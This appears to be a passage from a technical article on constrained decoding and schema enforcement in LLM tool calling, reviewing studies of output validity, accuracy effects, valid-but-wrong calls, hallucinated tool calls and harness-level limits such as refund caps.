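The valid-output figures are shares of all schemas, including those an engine rejected. The first five rows use Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, while the OpenAI and Google rows use those companies' own models. Even at that size, Llama satisfied 90% of the function-calling schemas without constrained decoding, and the best engine raised that to 96%.

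OpenAI's and Google's services rejected far more schemas than the open engines did, but nearly always produced valid output for those they accepted. Geng and colleagues conclude that these companies chose to support only the features they could enforce reliably. The open engines violated more of the schemas they accepted. Outlines, one of the open engines, often failed because it took longer than the 40 seconds allowed.

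In a separate set of tests covering 45 categories of JSON Schema features, XGrammar let through at least one invalid example in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in one. When an engine ignores a rule, the output may break the schema even though the constraint is on, and the developer gets no warning.

The tests date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since, so the eng​ines' ranking may no longer hold. A developer can repeat this kind of test by generating calls with the current engine and checking them with an independent validator.

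### Does it make answers worse?

Some researchers argue that imposing a schema reduces a model's accuracy. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a small model may need to write down partial results to solve a problem, but a rigid schema forces it to leave them out or put them into fields designed for software. Following the format could also use up a substantial part of the capacity of a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and the model could then give a wrong answer in a valid format.

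Blocking a token can also push a model into a sequence it would be unlikely to write otherwise. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the correct answer is 89000 but the model is about to write "89,000". The software blocks the comma because the number format doesn't allow it, and the model continues with zeros and ends up with 890000. A refund call with that error would match the schema but have the wrong amount.

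Measurements so far mostly favour constrained decoding. On three reasoning tasks, Geng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B did at least as well with each of the four open engines as without one. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, earlier studies found losses from constrained decoding because they often compared a model that reasoned freely with one that had to reason inside JSON, which changed the prompt and format as well as the decoding. When Nguyen's team kept the prompt and format the same for ten open models, constrained decoding consistently matched or beat unconstrained decoding.

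In one test, the models had to join the last letters of several names. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% when it reasoned inside constrained JSON, with large differences between prompts. It scored 86.8% when it reasoned in plain text and a second model extracted the answer, and 89.9% when that extraction was constrained. Reasoning inside JSON lowered the score, while constraining only the final answer raised it slightly.

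They also prove that the constraint can't make the correct answer less likely if the schema allows that answer and the prompt and the reasoning before it are the same with and without the constraint. The constrained probability of a complete answer is its original probability divided by the value of Z at each step. No Z is greater than 1, so the division can't lower the probability. In the refund example, it raised the probability of the correct call from 78% to 79.6%.

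In tool calling, the model usually has to write JSON whether or not decoding is constrained, so the relevant comparison is the same-format one. The last condition can still fail. If a customer received the wrong item, none of the shop's three refund reasons applies. An unconstrained model might write "wrong item", and the developer would learn from the validation error that the list is incomplete. With constrained decoding, the model has to choose "damaged", "late" or "missing", so the call passes validation and the gap goes unnoticed.

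### Valid calls that are still wrong

A grammar can stop a model from inventing parameters without making more of its calls correct. The simplest example is *HobbyLM*, which tested a 500-million-parameter model on 400 requests, with and without a grammar that allowed only declared tool names and argument names but left the values free. With the grammar, invented parameters fell from 3.8% to 0.0%, but the share of calls that exactly matched the reference stayed at 38.5%.

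In the remaining errors, the model chose the wrong declared tool or gave a value in a different form, such as `us` instead of `US`. This very small model makes many such mistakes, so a larger one would score much higher. But the test shows that removing every invented parameter can fail to increase the number of correct calls, probably because the calls with invented parameters had other faults too.

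Li's test, OrderBench, comes closer to a real transaction. It has 300 customer requests for a restaurant with seven menu items, and fixed rules determine the right response to each. The model has to accept the order, ask a question or refuse for safety reasons. Li ran four open models twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider's strict mode. An order counts as unsafe if the model accepts something it shouldn't, such as a dish that conflicts with the customer's allergy:

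| Model | Valid: prompt only | Valid: strict | Right: prompt only | Right: strict | Unsafe: prompt only | Unsafe: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 83.0% | 81.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% | 100% | 31.7% | 36.0% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 100% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.7% | 100% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 45.0% | 41.7% |

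The models made mistakes in two orders that fitted the schema. One customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and Qwen put avocado in both. Another mentioned a peanut allergy and asked for satay noodles, and Gemma accepted the order.

For Llama, strict mode made 94 more outputs valid but only 13 more correct, a gain that could be due to chance. If all of Llama's correct outputs were valid, a validator in the harness would have let through 206 outputs without strict mode, 111 of them wrong, and all 300 with it, 192 of them wrong. Even so, unsafe orders fell from 40 to 25, so strict mode didn't simply turn invalid outputs into dangerous ones.

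Li wrote the requests from templates to cover difficult cases, and an order counts as wrong even if it only leaves out a default size, so these percentages aren't error rates for real restaurants. None of gpt-oss-120b's errors in strict mode was unsafe.

Li recommends strict output followed by a check against the menu and the safety rules. If that check fails on something like an allergy, the harness should ask the customer instead of repairing the order.

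Another remedy, which OpenAI recommends, is for the program to supply values it already has instead of making the model fill them in. If a customer has selected an order on the shop's website, the refund tool doesn't need an `order_id` argument, because the harness can supply it. The harness can also take the price from the order record. The model then can't swap two digits or write the price in cents.

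The same approach works when a model presents a tool's results to a user. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang ran 200 trials with an AI travel agent and found that the model corrupted 11% to 13% of the values in flight lists, for example by changing a time. Enforcing a schema did no better than asking for ordinary text. When the software sent the flight data directly to the user's screen, every value was right. These errors came after the tool call but had the same cause, because the model was copying data the program already had.

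### When a repaired name hides the failure

Some harnesses replace a bad tool name instead of rejecting it. When tools are available, HobbyLM's harness starts the model's reply with the bracket that opens a list of calls, changes the predicted name to the closest declared one, and repairs the JSON if necessary. The developer chose this approach because training the small model to decline unsuitable requests had reduced its accuracy on simple calls from 22.7% to 0.7%.

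Suppose a customer wants a replacement for a cracked mug, but the shop has declared only `issue_refund` and `get_order`. The model calls `issue_replacement`. An exact name check rejects the call, and the model can tell the customer that it has no way to send a new mug. If the harness instead substitutes the closest declared name, it runs `issue_refund`. The order number, the price and the reason "damaged" all fit that tool's schema, so the customer receives a refund of €18.50 instead of a new mug, and the log shows no error.

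Constrained decoding can lead to the same refund without a repair. `issue_replacement` and `issue_refund` both begin with `issue_re`. Once the model has written that prefix, the software blocks `placement` and allows only `fund`.

The risk is greatest when the developer also forces a call, because the model can't answer in text. Liu and colleagues did this in one of their tests. In a shop, the model then needs a declared tool it can call when the others don't fit, such as one for asking the customer a question. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B similar extra functions.

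### Calls based on false assumptions

A call can also fit the schema and the user's request but fail because it relies on something that doesn't exist. *StateMirror* reports these "hallucinated tool calls" in 43.9% of coding-agent runs. A call is hallucinated if any condition the action needs in order to work is false when the call is made. In one example, the agent imports `env` from a module that contains only `Env`.

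The 43.9% is therefore mostly not a count of broken schemas. The researchers found 9,595 hallucinated calls among 120,801 (7.9%), with these causes:

| False assumption | Share of hallucinated calls |
|---|---|
| Files and folders | 43.3% |
| Python modules and names | 41.9% |
| Tool-call schema | 12.7% |
| Other | 2.0% |

Calls that broke a tool's schema made up 1.0% of all calls. They were heavily concentrated in 101 runs (2.3% of all runs), which averaged 12 such calls each. The sample contains more than four times as many failed runs as successful ones, and the failed runs had more hallucinated calls.

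Most of these failures produced an error message, but they still used up many steps and tokens. When an agent recovered, it took a median of three extra steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30.3% of traceable episodes, the agent never successfully retried the action and continued for a median of 18 steps before failing the task.

The researchers built a program to catch such calls before they run. It identifies the files, modules and settings a call needs and looks for them in the project without changing anything. In a test on 2,508 actions, it detected 72% of the hallucinated calls, and 94% of its warnings were correct. It typically took 1.5 milliseconds, while language models given the same task took around 15 seconds and were less accurate.

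After a warning, agents corrected about 95% of flagged calls. By the retry formula, detecting 72% of the errors and repairing 95% of those would leave 31%, cutting the error rate from 7.9% to 2.5%. On 79 tasks known to involve such errors, the program cut running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8% without changing how many tasks the agents solved. The savings across all tasks would be smaller.

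### Relying on the model or enforcing the rules

Some tool-calling harnesses, such as Claude Code, rely on the model to follow the declared schema and silently repair small errors. This keeps the harness simple and avoids a retry when the intended call is obvious. The leading models also break schemas so rarely that a stricter system would have few violations to handle.

The limits of strict mode are another reason for this approach. A developer with more than 20 tools can't make them all strict in one request to Claude, and Anthropic suggests reserving strict mode for critical tools and relying on "Claude's natural adherence for simpler tools". Ronacher suspects that Claude Code leaves strict mode off because of these limits. He also thinks fighting a model's learned habits is probably futile for a developer who wants its best performance.

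But those limits apply only to constrained decoding. A validator in the harness can check any number of tools against the full schema, including a maximum refund, and it adds no tokens when the call is correct. Low average error rates are a weak reason to leave it out, because a new model version can create a problem without any change to the harness, as Opus 4.8's invented keys showed. Ronacher had been sceptical of constrained decoding because it might affect quality, but this case convinced him that harnesses need stronger guarantees somewhere.

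Quiet repair is safe when a call has only one sensible reading, such as when the harness changes the string "18.50" to the number 18.50. But a customer in Germany would write the price as "18,50", and a model might copy it that way. If the harness removes the comma as a thousands separator, the shop refunds €1,850, whereas returning an error message would have required one retry.

The case for enforcement is strongest for rules about what an assistant may do, because schema checks can't detect most out-of-scope calls. A shop can enforce these rules outside the model and its harness. For instance, the payment service could refuse any refund from the assistant's account that brings total refunds for an order above €15. Unlike a maximum in the schema, this limit would also stop a larger refund split into two smaller ones. It would work the same after a change of model, host or prompt.

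Fixed rules can also block good calls, and they take work to maintain. StateMirror's program wrongly flagged 64 of the 1,107 sound actions in its test, or 5.8%, and each false alarm can cause an unnecessary retry. A refund limit will sometimes delay a customer with a valid claim. A limit also doesn't check whether anyone asked for a refund, so a €12 refund to a customer who only asked about opening hours would still go through. The shop could prevent that by having its website, not the model, ask the customer to confirm each refund.
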